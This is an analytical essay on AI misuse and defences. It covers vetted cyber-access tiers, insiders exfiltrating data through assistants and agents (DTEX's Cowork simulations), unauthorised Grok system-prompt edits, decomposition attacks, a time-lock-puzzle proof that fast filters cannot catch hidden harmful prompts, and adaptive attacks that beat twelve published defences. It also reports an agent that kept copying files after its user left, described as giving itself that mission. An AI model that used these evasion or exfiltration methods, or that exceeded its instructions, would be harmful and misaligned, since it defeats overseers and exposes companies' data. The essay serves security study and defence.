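OpenAI's solution is to vet people before they make requests. It began with a pilot alongside an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the pilot as an "identity and trust-based framework". In August 2026, the company added two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, announced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). In late November 2026, OpenAI described the levels as follows.

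| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Ordinary users | Approved individuals and organisations | Approved organisations, with few exceptions |
| General models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on Astra | Fewer refusals on more models, including Astra |
| Specialised cyber models | None | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with a further approval |
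| Intended work | Code review, patching | Malware analysis, incident response | Penetration testing, developing exploits |

An individual who applies for Blue needs a paid account and has to prove their identity. They also need a physical security key, a small device for signing in. OpenAI turns off password sign-in and codes sent by email or text message for these accounts. Existing individual users had until 1 October 2026 to meet the new requirements. Organisations go through a separate process, which includes the stronger checks for Red.

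Daybreak links a person to an account much more securely than ServiceNow did. BodySnatcher required a victim's email address, while signing in to a Daybreak account requires a security key or another strong sign-in method. But this protection can also lock out a real owner, as Doug's refusal would have. OpenAI warns users that if they lose all their sign-in methods and recovery keys, they may never get back into their accounts.

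After approval, an organisation still has to enable the extra capabilities for particular employees or projects, and many tools also require the user to turn them on for a request. OpenAI forbids companies to build Daybreak into products for their own customers. Otherwise an unvetted customer could use the company's approval, which would make the product a confused deputy.

For the most sensitive work, the programme relies on a record in OpenAI's systems instead of a claim in the prompt. An operator from GTG-1002 could still claim to be a security tester, but that wouldn't give him access to GPT-6 Cyber. The claim could still help him with the general models, which everyone else continues to use under standard safeguards. Those safeguards have to separate harmful requests from ordinary technical ones, and a group can try to get past them by splitting an attack into harmless-looking tasks,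 without proving its identity.

Verification also can't establish whether a tester has permission to attack a given target. OpenAI allows Daybreak users to test systems they don't own only with explicit authorisation, and it holds them responsible for staying within the approved scope. A tester under contract to one company could point the model at that company's competitor, and his identity would still be genuine and his security key would still work. OpenAI's rules prohibit hacking with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond what the owner authorised, but an identity document doesn't show a tester's intent or what the owner has authorised.

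The review before approval may catch some bad applicants. OpenAI asks organisations about their security work and how they intend to use the models, so a front company would need a convincing business as well as a name. A state could set one up, and it's hard to judge from outside how often the review would catch one. Approving an organisation also means relying on it to choose the right employees, some of whom may have been hired under a false identity.

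OpenAI does gain someone to hold responsible. GTG-1002 could lose an anonymous account and open another, but a person who has shown an identity document, or a firm that has passed a review, has more to lose from a ban. This should deter people with a career or business to protect. It will matter less to a foreign intelligence service using a front company that it can abandon with little loss.

Verification also lets an attacker who passes it do more harm. In tests by Mao and colleagues, proof of identity made orchestrators more willing to trust a subagent that had a harmful instruction. Similarly, OpenAI deliberately reduces refusals for people it has approved. A Daybreak account is therefore more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one, and an insider at an approved firm may already have Daybreak access.

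## Insiders who misuse the access they were given

An insider doesn't have to fool anyone. Suppose Carol works in sales at Alice's company and has secretly accepted a job with a competitor. She signs in under her own name and looks for files she is allowed to open. Dishonest employees took customer lists long before language models existed, and Carol could do the same without an AI assistant. But an assistant makes the search easier and can find files she didn't know she could open.

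### How an assistant helps a dishonest employee

Without an assistant, Carol has to know roughly what she is looking for. She can browse folders or search for words she expects a file to contain, but a search for "discounts" won't find a spreadsheet that lists them as "Q3 adjustments". An assistant that searches by meaning may well find it. She can ask the assistant which large customers are unhappy and what the company has offered to keep them.

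The answer can also combine sources, which according to Microsoft include mail, chats, documents, calendars and meetings. A complaint in a chat and a price in a contract may each be of little use to a competitor, but together they show which customer to call and what to offer.

Carol may not need to download anything either. A summary of forty contracts fits on a page, and she can photograph it on her screen. A company that looks for thieves by counting downloads would miss this. Even real downloads can be a poor signal. CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat* points out that monitoring can detect downloads from SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared documents, but they may not stand out to the people who defend the network. Some employees download sensitive files every day as part of their work.

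Summaries have drawbacks for a thief. The model may leave out a customer or get a price wrong, and a buyer who wants source code or a full customer database still needs the files. Carol also has to type what she wants, so if the company keeps her prompts, it has a plain-English record of her interests, which a folder full of opened files wouldn't provide.

### Permissions that nobody used

Although Copilot can open only what its user can open, Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* calls oversharing the largest data security risk in deploying Copilot. Oversharing means giving more people access to a file than need it.

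Microsoft gives the example of a SharePoint site that holds sensitive personnel documents and is open to a group called "Everyone except external users". Before the company turned on Copilot, any employee could read these documents, but only by finding the site, and perhaps nobody did. With Copilot on, the documents come up whenever an employee asks a question that matches them, even if the employee doesn't suspect that the site exists.

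Employees can end up with more access than they need without anyone making a reckless decision. Microsoft names "broken permission inheritance" as one cause. A folder normally takes its permissions from the site that contains it, but if someone has given it separate ones, it can stay open after the site's owner restricts the site. TechTarget's *Understand Microsoft Copilot security concerns* also describes employees who keep the permissions of a former role and may not realise it, while Copilot continues to use them.

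This happened in the Australian government's 2024 trial of Copilot. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI* reports that some participants reached documents they should not have had permission to see, which their organisations hadn't properly secured before adopting Copilot. One agency's representative blamed poor management of SharePoint and said it was "not a Copilot issue".

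The representative is right about the cause, but the files had been just as open the year before, and people noticed them only when Copilot brought them up. The evaluation doesn't count these cases or describe any theft, so we can't use it to estimate how often oversharing leads to harm. Honest users did come across such documents during a trial, and someone looking for them would presumably have found more.

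The evaluation also reports that Copilot didn't work with the marks some agencies used to show how sensitive a document was, which they applied with a product called Janusseal. Interviewees worried that staff might gain access to restricted information as a result. Microsoft replied that this was a labelling issue, not a security issue, and that Copilot had a built-in safeguard against it.

A company can remove the excess permissions, although some employees will lose access they rely on. It also has to repeat the work, because people keep creating files, joining groups and sending sharing links. Even a perfect clean-up would leave Carol with access to the sales records, since she needs them for her job.

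### DTEX's test with a workplace agent

An agent can also move the data from one service to another. In June 2026 DTEX, which sells software for detecting insider threats, published a test of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cowork's Dispatch feature lets users send it instructions from their phones. DTEX's *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity* describes two simulated thefts in detail.

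In the first, a researcher sent an instruction from a phone to Cowork on a desktop computer. Cowork used a browser plugin to open Salesforce, a service where companies keep their sales records, and had Salesforce's own AI, Agentforce, summarise the deals the company was in danger of losing. Cowork then opened Outlook and pasted the summary into a draft email. The plugin used a Salesforce session where the user was already signed in, so the agent did not have to log in.

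In the second, Cowork packed selected files into an archive and sent it through its own app. DTEX's software recorded the archive going to one of Anthropic's servers.

The first simulation took 24 minutes and the second took 10. CyberScoop reports that the researchers used simple, single prompts and spent "between 10-30 minutes preparing" to take the data out. DTEX timed the simulations from start to finish, so CyberScoop's range probably covers each whole simulation rather than preparation beforehand.

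These figures are weak evidence of how much faster theft has become. DTEX describes only two simulations and didn't time a person doing the same tasks. Carol could probably paste some notes on troubled deals into an email in less than 24 minutes. Alex Desmond, who directs DTEX's work on insider threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the process took "a couple of hours" six months earlier, but neither source gives measurements to support the comparison.

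DTEX also claims that agents directed from a phone can explore a system, collect data, remove it and cover their tracks in under half an hour. Neither simulation included covering tracks, and the first stopped at an unsent draft. It seems fair that DTEX didn't try to complete every step of a theft, since it says it already knew that some were possible, such as sending the draft.

The test is more informative about what a company can see. Carol could send prompts from the phone while away from her desk, and DTEX's software couldn't read them. Since the agent works under her account, its actions are hard to tell apart from her own. Windows even recorded its own core software, instead of Cowork, as the creator of the new archive. But the messages Cowork sent from the desktop to Anthropic contained the agent's goals and reasoning almost word for word, so a company that inspects this traffic could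 reconstruct much of what happened.

CyberScoop notes that DTEX didn't exploit any software flaw, so Anthropic has nothing to patch, whereas Microsoft could patch EchoLeak. It also warns that a company without a record of the prompts may never learn whether the agent malfunctioned or followed malicious instructions. This could help Carol if the company suspects a leak, because she can claim that the agent read and obeyed an email from someone like Bob, which Bob's attack shows is possible.

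DTEX recommends its own product as the first remedy. Five days after the advisory, DTEX (2026) launched an expanded version that it says can infer the intent of people and agents. The company reported that an agent at one early customer had exposed sensitive data while staying within its permissions and its intended workflow. DTEX doesn't name the customer or describe the data, so outsiders can't check this. The simulations are easier to believe because they used ordinary functions of products that other companies have and can test.

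### People hired under false identities

Carol got her job honestly, but CyberScoop reports that over the past few years, Western IT and cybersecurity companies have received many applications from people who secretly work for the North Korean government. The salaries of those who are hired help North Korea evade sanctions and pay for its nuclear programme, and their jobs can give them access to sensitive data.

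Once the company hires such a person, he has the same access as any insider and can misuse it in the same ways as Carol. He doesn't need to lie in his prompts, because a new employee has good reason to ask where things are and how the company works.

An assistant may help the fraudulent employee more than it helps Carol, who has spent years learning which folders matter and which colleagues keep good notes. A new employee's ignorance of these things used to give the company some protection, but search by meaning removes much of it. Microsoft similarly warns that a thief who takes over a single account can use AI to explore every document that account can reach. The fraudulent employee can do this without stealing an account, so old permissions that grant access to "everyone" are especially risky with him.

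Desmond predicted to CyberScoop that giving such a person AI tools would make stealing data easier. The article doesn't name a case in which a North Korean worker used a company's assistant to steal. A worker whose main task is to send his salary home would also have a reason to avoid anything that might get him fired, though he might steal once he expected to lose the job anyway.

### Careless disclosure

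Employees also disclose data without meaning any harm. TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* describes people who use personal chatbot accounts at work because they find these tools easier to use, or because their employer hasn't provided a chatbot. Someone who pastes a contract into such a chatbot to get a summary sends it outside the company and may break company policy, but they are trying to do their job, so they lack the unauthorised purpose that makes someone an insider.

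Rob Juncker, chief product officer at the security vendor Mimecast, told a conference about an employee who built an agent to gather research data and gave it his own login. The agent went through all the organisation's files on OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, and copied the data to a cloud storage account. The employee later left, but the IT department never disabled his account and the agent kept running. Security tools eventually detected the large number of automated requests.

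Juncker says the agent gave itself this mission. He doesn't identify the company or quote the employee's instructions, so readers can't check whether the agent exceeded them. Carol could deliberately set up the same thing before leaving for the competitor, and the file records might look identical. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would need the agent's instructions and perhaps evidence from outside the computer system, such as Carol's job offer.

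This makes it hard to say how common malice is. TechTarget cites a report by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, that attributes 53% of insider events to negligence or error, 20% to users compromised or manipulated by someone else, and 27% to malicious intent. These shares depend on which events companies noticed and what motives they assigned to them. A careful thief is less likely to appear in the figures than an employee who emails the wrong customer. Most of the 20% would also count as the work of outsiders and impostors under the definitions used here.

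Another vendor, Harmonic Security, reports that 4.37% of prompts and 22% of files uploaded to generative AI tools contain confidential information. Juncker used these figures to estimate that a company whose 100 employees each send 20 prompts a day would leak 80 prompts and about 400 files in that time. The prompt estimate roughly follows from the figures, but the file estimate requires an uploaded file with each of the 2,000 prompts. Neither estimate measures how many employees meant harm.

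### Insiders who change the system

Some insiders can alter an AI system as well as read from it. While Carol's theft affects the files she takes, an employee who can edit the training code or the system prompt may change how the model behaves for everyone who uses it.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 who it said had "maliciously" interfered with the training of an AI model, according to BBC News' *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* (2024). The company denied reports of more than $10 million in damage and said that its commercial operations, including its large language models, were unaffected.

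Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that ByteDance then sued the former intern and a Beijing court accepted the case. The company wanted 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) notes that it's unusual in China for a company to sue an intern, and for so much money.

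TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) gives the fullest account of the accusation. ByteDance alleges that the intern, a doctoral student surnamed Tian, tampered with a research project's code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources.

The dismissal and the lawsuit are well established. The claims about the tampering, the motive and the size of the loss come from ByteDance, and these reports appeared before any judgment. The court's acceptance of the case means only that it agreed to hear it. ByteDance also had reason to describe the damage as large when seeking compensation from the intern and as small when reassuring customers. These descriptions could both be true if the tampering wasted researchers' time and computing power on a project that no customer used.

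If ByteDance's account is right, a junior employee with access to the code could disrupt a project for weeks. Training runs often fail for innocent reasons, so colleagues may spend a long time looking for an ordinary bug before they suspect a colleague.

A system prompt is much easier to change than a model's training, because it is ordinary text and an edit can take effect in the next conversation. In 2025, xAI acknowledged two unauthorised changes to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. In February, users found an instruction in the prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added it without approval because they thought it would help.

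In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI said that early on 14 May someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes and changed the prompt to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. xAI didn't name the person or explain the motive.

Users could see Grok's strange replies, and xAI confirmed that an edited prompt had caused them. But outsiders have only the company's word that nobody in charge had approved the edits. If a manager with the authority to do so had ordered either edit, that case would not be insider misuse. The February case is hard to classify even on Babuschkin's account, because the employee had no permission to make the edit but apparently meant well, which puts it closer to carelessness than to sabotage.

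Both edits were also easy to notice. A chatbot that brings up South Africa in unrelated conversations attracts attention within hours, but one that slightly favours a supplier could go unnoticed for months. After the May incident, xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and it began to publish Grok's prompts. Outsiders can read what xAI says the prompt contains, but they still can't see who wrote or approved it.

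## Why text alone does not reveal deceptive intent

Alice's manager, Dana, emails her: "What was Project X's revenue last quarter? I need it for the board." Alice has set her assistant to answer such questions automatically. The next day, Bob sends the same two sentences under Dana's name. The assistant should answer Dana and refuse Bob, but if it sees only the name and the text, the two messages are identical.

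### The same words from two people

The argument that no reader can do this reliably has four steps:

1. An honest and a dishonest request can consist of exactly the same words.
2. What separates them is who is asking, whether that person has a right to the answer, and what they want it for.
3. These facts often lie outside the context.
4. So nobody who has only the text, human or model, can always tell the two requests apart.

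Suppose a reader refuses this message with probability *p*. Since Dana and Bob send identical words, the reader wrongly refuses Dana with probability *p* and wrongly answers Bob with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1 however clever the reader is, so a stricter reader can refuse Bob more often only by also refusing Dana more often.

Bhatt and colleagues make the first two steps with Bob's hidden request for the revenue, but their example is imperfect because the hidden sentence contains a clue. A manager wouldn't ask for the figure as a meeting date. Bob needed that odd format to get the figure past Alice. If nobody reviews the reply, he can ask for the figure directly, in exactly the words Dana would use.

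Attackers choose their own words, so they can copy an honest request whenever one would get them what they want. Reading requests is still useful because many attackers write clumsily or ask for things that no honest person would want.

The company's mail system may be able to show whether a message came from Dana's account, and the revenue file's ACL records whether she is allowed to see the file. Carol's purpose is much harder to establish, because the only evidence of it may be a job offer she keeps at home.

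OpenAI gives a similar example from programming. "Find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone who wants to repair the code or from someone who wants to attack a system that runs it. Vetting customers only partly solves this problem, and OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

Filters that screen text before an agent reads it have the same problem. As OpenAI puts it, they have to detect a lie "often without necessary context". The restructuring email's claim of full authorisation could be true at another company, where the same email would be routine. To recognise the lie, a filter would need a record of what the recipient's employer has authorised, and the email doesn't contain one.

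*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about faked voices and video. It proposes looking for three signs of deception in a call. An examiner can find pressure tactics, such as urgency, in the transcript alone. Judging whether the conversation is coherent also requires its history and the company's usual procedures. Judging whether the caller has the identity and authority they claim requires independent records or a check through another channel. The paper proposes labelling unchecked claims "unverified" instead of guessing, and notes that urgency can be genuine, as it is when Dana's board is waiting.

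### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

Bob can also split his request into separate questions. Suppose the assistant refuses to tell him Project X's revenue but will tell anyone the unit price, $1,750, and the number of units shipped, 4,000. Bob asks for the price from one account and the number from another, then multiplies them to get $7 million. Someone who reads only one of his questions has no reason to refuse it.

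*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) strictly defines such tasks. The service refuses the harmful request if someone makes it directly. The attacker has a weaker model that can't complete the task alone but can divide it into several requests, each of which the service should allow in isolation. The combined answers are enough to complete the task, but no single answer is. Under this definition, answering each request is the correct decision on the available evidence, so a model with better judgement would also answer it.

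*Magnet* (2026) examines attacks in which each part goes to a new assistant with no shared history, so no single context contains the complete attack. It therefore looks for misuse in the capabilities that accumulate across sessions. This requires knowing which sessions belong together, and an attacker can hide the connection by using accounts that the service can't link. GTG-1002's operators also divided their attacks among separate instances of Claude, though Anthropic could eventually see the whole pattern of activity.

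When the whole task is visible in one conversation, models can become more cautious. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, put 75 questions from a public computer security forum to eight models, first directly and then in a conversation that worked through the task in stages. The models complied fully in 74.2% of cases when asked directly and in 57.2% after the staged conversation. Compliance fell in six of the eight models. Of the 105 responses that changed from compliance to refusal, 57 mentioned the earlier conversation.

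This is encouraging, but the staged conversations included the original request, which a careful attacker would leave out. The extra caution also affected honest users. Compliant responses to questions with a clear legitimate purpose fell from 199 to 180 out of 200.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a detector that usually judges a message correctly can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose a company's assistants receive one million messages, ten of which are malicious. A detector catches 95% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. On average, it produces these results:

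| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 9,999.9 | 10,009.4 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 989,990.1 | 989,990.6 |
| All messages | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The company gets about 10,000 alarms, of which nine or ten are real. At five minutes per alarm, an analyst would need more than 800 hours to review them. Catching every malicious message would add only half a real alarm on average. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest message in 105,000, instead of one in 100.

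Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this calculation to software that searches computer logs for signs of intrusion. He assumed a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intrusions. With a detection rate of 70% and only one false alarm per 100,000 entries, about 58% of alarms would be real. He doubted that detectors could achieve a false alarm rate that low, and he expected that frequent false alarms would lead security staff to ignore the system.

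Real detectors can be as unreliable as the hypothetical one above. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that when one text in ten contains a prompt injection, 89.3% of one detector's alarms are real. This share falls to 43.1% at one in a hundred and 7.0% at one in a thousand. These figures imply that the detector is about 75 times as likely to flag an injection as a harmless text, compared with 95 times for the hypothetical one. A simpler detector in the same benchmark gave heavy weight to words such as "internal", "system" and "guidelines", which are also common in honest office mail.

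Published tests can make detectors look more useful than they would be in an office. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. When they assumed that attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, one of their own detectors raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. That detector used the agents' tool calls and behaviour instead of the wording of messages, so the rarity of attacks is not only a problem for text filters.

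Better detectors will reduce false alarms, but a detector that reads only the text cannot distinguish an honest message from an attack with the same wording. Suppose a million messages include ten attacks, and one honest message in 10,000 has the same wording as one of those attacks. To catch all ten, the detector must also flag 100 honest messages, so at most one alarm in eleven can be real.

How much this matters depends on what the company does after an alarm. In the original example, if it blocks every flagged message, it loses 1% of its honest mail. If it only asks each flagged sender to confirm their sign-in, 10,000 false alarms may be tolerable.

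### What people use besides the words

The same calculation applies to screening people for deception in person. Fienberg (2002), in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, presented the findings of a US National Academies committee on lie detector tests for government employees. He gave the example of an agency with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. If the test is sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 people fail it, nearly all of them innocent. If the agency sets the test so that only about 40 innocent people fail, it catches two of the spies. The committee's full report, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), warns that an agency may have to stall the careers of many loyal employees or spend a great deal investigating them.

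Most people can refuse an absurd request without being able to detect lies, though. In their January 2026 IEEE Spectrum essay *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. They attribute the worker's refusal to three layers of human defence.

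People have instincts about what is normal, and they take particular care when a loss would be large or hard to reverse. They learn whom to trust by remembering who helped them and who cheated them. Employers train them in procedures, such as when to get approval and whom to call about a problem. People also stop and think again when something feels wrong, which Schneier and Raghavan call an "interruption reflex".

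Schneier and Raghavan argue that models lack these defences because they reduce all the layers of a situation to similarities between texts. A worker who is unsure might ask the boss, while a model tends to make the decision itself. Developers have trained it to give an answer and to please the user. Training also concentrates on typical cases rather than the unusual ones that attackers look for. The essay mentions a story about a Taco Bell ordering system that crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water, a request a human worker would have laughed at.

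Their claim that models are far more gullible than people now looks too sweeping, since about 6,000 emails failed to get the secret out of Irarrázaval's assistant. But the essay also shows how much people rely on information from outside the message. Ash refused the false Chris while it had a record of their earlier exchange, but complied in a new channel where it had no such record. A temporary worker who had never met Dana and couldn't phone her would be no better than the assistant at deciding which of the two emails to answer.

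Even people with all of these defences sometimes fall for a lie. Schneier and Raghavan describe a scammer in the 1990s and 2000s who phoned fast-food restaurants, claimed to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search employees. Such cases are a fair objection to anyone who would ban models for being fallible, but they don't refute the argument that text alone does not reveal deceptive intent, which applies to human readers too. Companies already employ people whom customers can deceive. In OpenAI's example of a customer support worker, the employer expects some deception and uses software to limit the refunds the worker can give.

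### More context, questions and better models

An assistant that is unsure about a request could ask questions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, tells it to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous and to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. Questions help when an honest user has been vague, but they do little to stop Bob, who can reply that he is Dana. The assistant also cannot question everyone about everything, because Anthropic considers excessive caution a real drawback.

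*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* discusses a user who claims to be a nurse. Once people learn that this claim gets them the answer they want, those who aren't nurses will make it too, so a model should rely only on signals that are hard to fake. The essay would accept a long chat history in which the user credibly comes across as a nurse. Faking such a history takes more effort than making a single claim, but a patient impostor could still do it.

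Asking for something an impostor can't provide works better, and it doesn't depend on judging whether a voice or picture is real. Ho and colleagues describe an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive, which the recipient stopped by asking about something the real executive would know. In Japan in 2026, a job applicant who may have been using a deepfake withdrew when the employer required them to attend in person.

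Extra context can supply facts that the message lacks. If software adds the verified sender and the revenue file's ACL, the assistant can distinguish Dana from Bob. But extra text that an attacker can write may make things worse. In another part of their study, Yang and colleagues put 50 ambiguous requests to the same eight models after a forged conversation in which the assistant had twice refused or twice accepted the request. The models complied in 57.8% of cases after the refusals and 81.0% after the acceptances, compared with 75.3% when asked directly.

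Nothing about the person asking had changed, so missing information doesn't explain these shifts. A perfect reader would have given the same answer each time, and better training might bring models closer to that. Asking what a perfect reader would do with the same context also helps diagnose other failures. If that reader would have answered correctly, the model has a fault that developers may be able to fix. Training can't fix a failure where even a perfect reader would have had to guess, because the necessary information is missing from the context.

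Ash's mistake was partly due to missing context, because its new channel lacked the earlier refusals, but a careful reader would still have hesitated to delete an owner's files based only on a display name. Schneier and Raghavan similarly regard overconfidence and eagerness to please as training choices, and the missing interruption reflex as an engineering deficiency. They don't know whether anyone can build a model that is immune to prompt injection while it receives trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel.

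OpenAI expects that a "maximally intelligent" model will eventually resist social engineering better than a person, although using one won't always be feasible or affordable. This is plausible, because such a model could notice inconsistencies that a busy employee would miss and wouldn't be swayed by forged precedents. But it still couldn't tell Dana's two sentences from Bob's identical ones by reading them more closely. It might check the sending account or call Dana back, and it would then succeed because it had information that wasn't in the message.

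## What proofs and tests show about detecting manipulation

When Bob copies Dana's email word for word, a filter fails because the message lacks the facts that would expose him. A filter can also fail when the message contains everything the filter needs. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this for filters that have less computing time than the model they protect. The proof uses a cryptographic tool called a time-lock puzzle.

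### Time-lock puzzles

A time-lock puzzle locks up a message so that anyone can read it, but only after a fixed amount of computing. In the version Ronald Rivest and colleagues proposed in 1996, the sender multiplies two large prime numbers, $p$ and $q$, to get $n$. She also chooses a random number $r$ and a number of steps $t$. The key that unlocks the message is

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where "mod $n$" means the remainder after dividing by $n$.

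Someone who knows only $n$, $r$ and $t$ has to start with $r$ and square it modulo $n$ $t$ times in a row. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The sender knows $p$ and $q$, so she can get the same key faster by computing $e = 2^t \bmod (p-1)(q-1)$ and then $r^e \bmod n$.

For example, take $p = 5$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, so $n = 55$. The solver starts from 2 and gets 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and finally 16. The sender divides $2^{10} = 1024$ by 40, gets a remainder of 24, and finds that $2^{24} \bmod 55$ is also 16, which takes five multiplications instead of ten. The saving is small, and anyone can factor 55. But if the primes have 300 digits and $t$ is in the billions, the sender needs a few thousand multiplications and the solver needs billions.

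### A harmful prompt inside an innocent one

Ball and colleagues consider a filter in front of a powerful model that nobody fully trusts. The filter reads each prompt and either rejects it or passes it on. The filter's developers can train it by trying prompts on the model, but they can't use the model's internals. The filter has to let nearly all innocent prompts through, since otherwise it could block every harmful prompt by rejecting everything. It also has to run much faster than the model, because a company with a trustworthy filter as capable as its model could use the filter instead.

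Suppose a program writes innocent prompts by choosing each word at random, with probabilities that depend on the words so far. At some point "can you" and "could you" are equally likely, so the program tosses a coin to choose between them. Anyone who knows the probabilities can work out the result of the toss from "could you". When the choices aren't equally likely, the program carries any unused randomness over to the next word, so a long enough prompt reveals a string of tosses.

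The attacker replaces the coin tosses used to generate an innocent prompt with a string containing a time-lock puzzle and a harmful prompt encrypted with the puzzle's solution. Without the solution, the string looks random, so a filter that lacks the time to solve the puzzle cannot tell the resulting prompt from an innocent one. The model recovers the string from the prompt's wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the harmful prompt and follows it.

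One complication is that a product of two primes doesn't look quite random, so the attacker has to scramble it and the model has to try several candidates. But for any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there is a model and an equally fast way of writing harmful prompts for it, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell those prompts from the innocent ones. Such a filter faces the same trade-off as someone reading Dana's and Bob's emails.

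### How much the theorem assumes

The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that Claude or GPT-6 Astra is one of them. Ball and colleagues built their model to decode hidden prompts, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may look contrived. So the theorem rules out a fast filter that works for every possible model, but a filter might still work well for a particular product.

They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography tend to become real ones. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts, which used a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. That is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't show how often this happens. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) describes a cruder, related technique that has already appeared in practice, which keeps harmful instructions encrypted until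 the AI system itself decrypts them. A filter could reject any text it can't read, but this wouldn't help against the prompts in the theorem, which are readable.

The proof also depends on time-lock puzzles being secure. Nobody has proved that repeated squaring has no shortcut for people who don't know the primes, although cryptographers have looked for a shortcut since 1996 without finding one. A large quantum computer would break this version of the puzzle, but newer versions use a different mathematical problem that may withstand one.

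The limit on the filter's speed matters most in practice, because a filter with as much time as the model could solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues extend the result to slower and more powerful filters, but only if the model has been set up to help the attacker. In one version the model and the attacker share a secret key, and in another the attacker encrypts the prompt with the model's public key. Either arrangement is effectively a deliberate back door, so it is a greater concern for a company with reason to distrust its model's supplier than for one that only receives email from Bob.

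### Filters on the output

A filter can instead check the model's answer before anyone sees it. Ball and colleagues prove that this can fail too, even though the filter sees both the prompt and the answer, which should make checking easier, and even if it runs for longer than the model did. For any model, they construct another of similar speed whose harmful answers no efficient filter can tell from the first model's.

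This proof is more artificial than the one for prompts. It again hides the harmful message in a time-lock puzzle, but this puzzle takes too long for any practical filter to solve. The proof defines an answer as harmful based on the puzzle's contents, using a function that represents the answer's real-world consequences. Neither the model nor the filter has access to this function.

The harm in some real answers is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues imagine a business plan that saves money by subtly steering the company away from certain kinds of client. Bob's meeting date, with a revenue figure hidden in it, is a simpler example. Ball and colleagues say that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. A payroll table about to go to a supplier is one such case.

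They also consider filters that rewrite a prompt before passing it on, which might destroy a message hidden in the choice of words. They use research on watermarks, hidden marks that let a developer prove that a text came from its model. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, an attacker can hide a harmful prompt so that it survives the same editing.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. The proofs support this for filters that must judge content and work with any model. They don't cover checks that ignore content, such as whether a user is on a file's access control list.

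### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Developers usually test a filter by running a fixed set of known attacks against it and publishing the percentage that succeed. This can overstate how well the filter works against real attackers, because developers often build it using similar attacks, and a real attacker who fails once will try something else.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, tries some attacks, sees which came closest to succeeding and uses those to produce the next batch. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, automated this process in three ways. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

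Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, where users try to get a model to break its developer's rules. The others are meant to stop prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
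| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers | 96% and 98%, with two methods |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate model to flag suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | 71% |
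| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a test model from repeating a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless task and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

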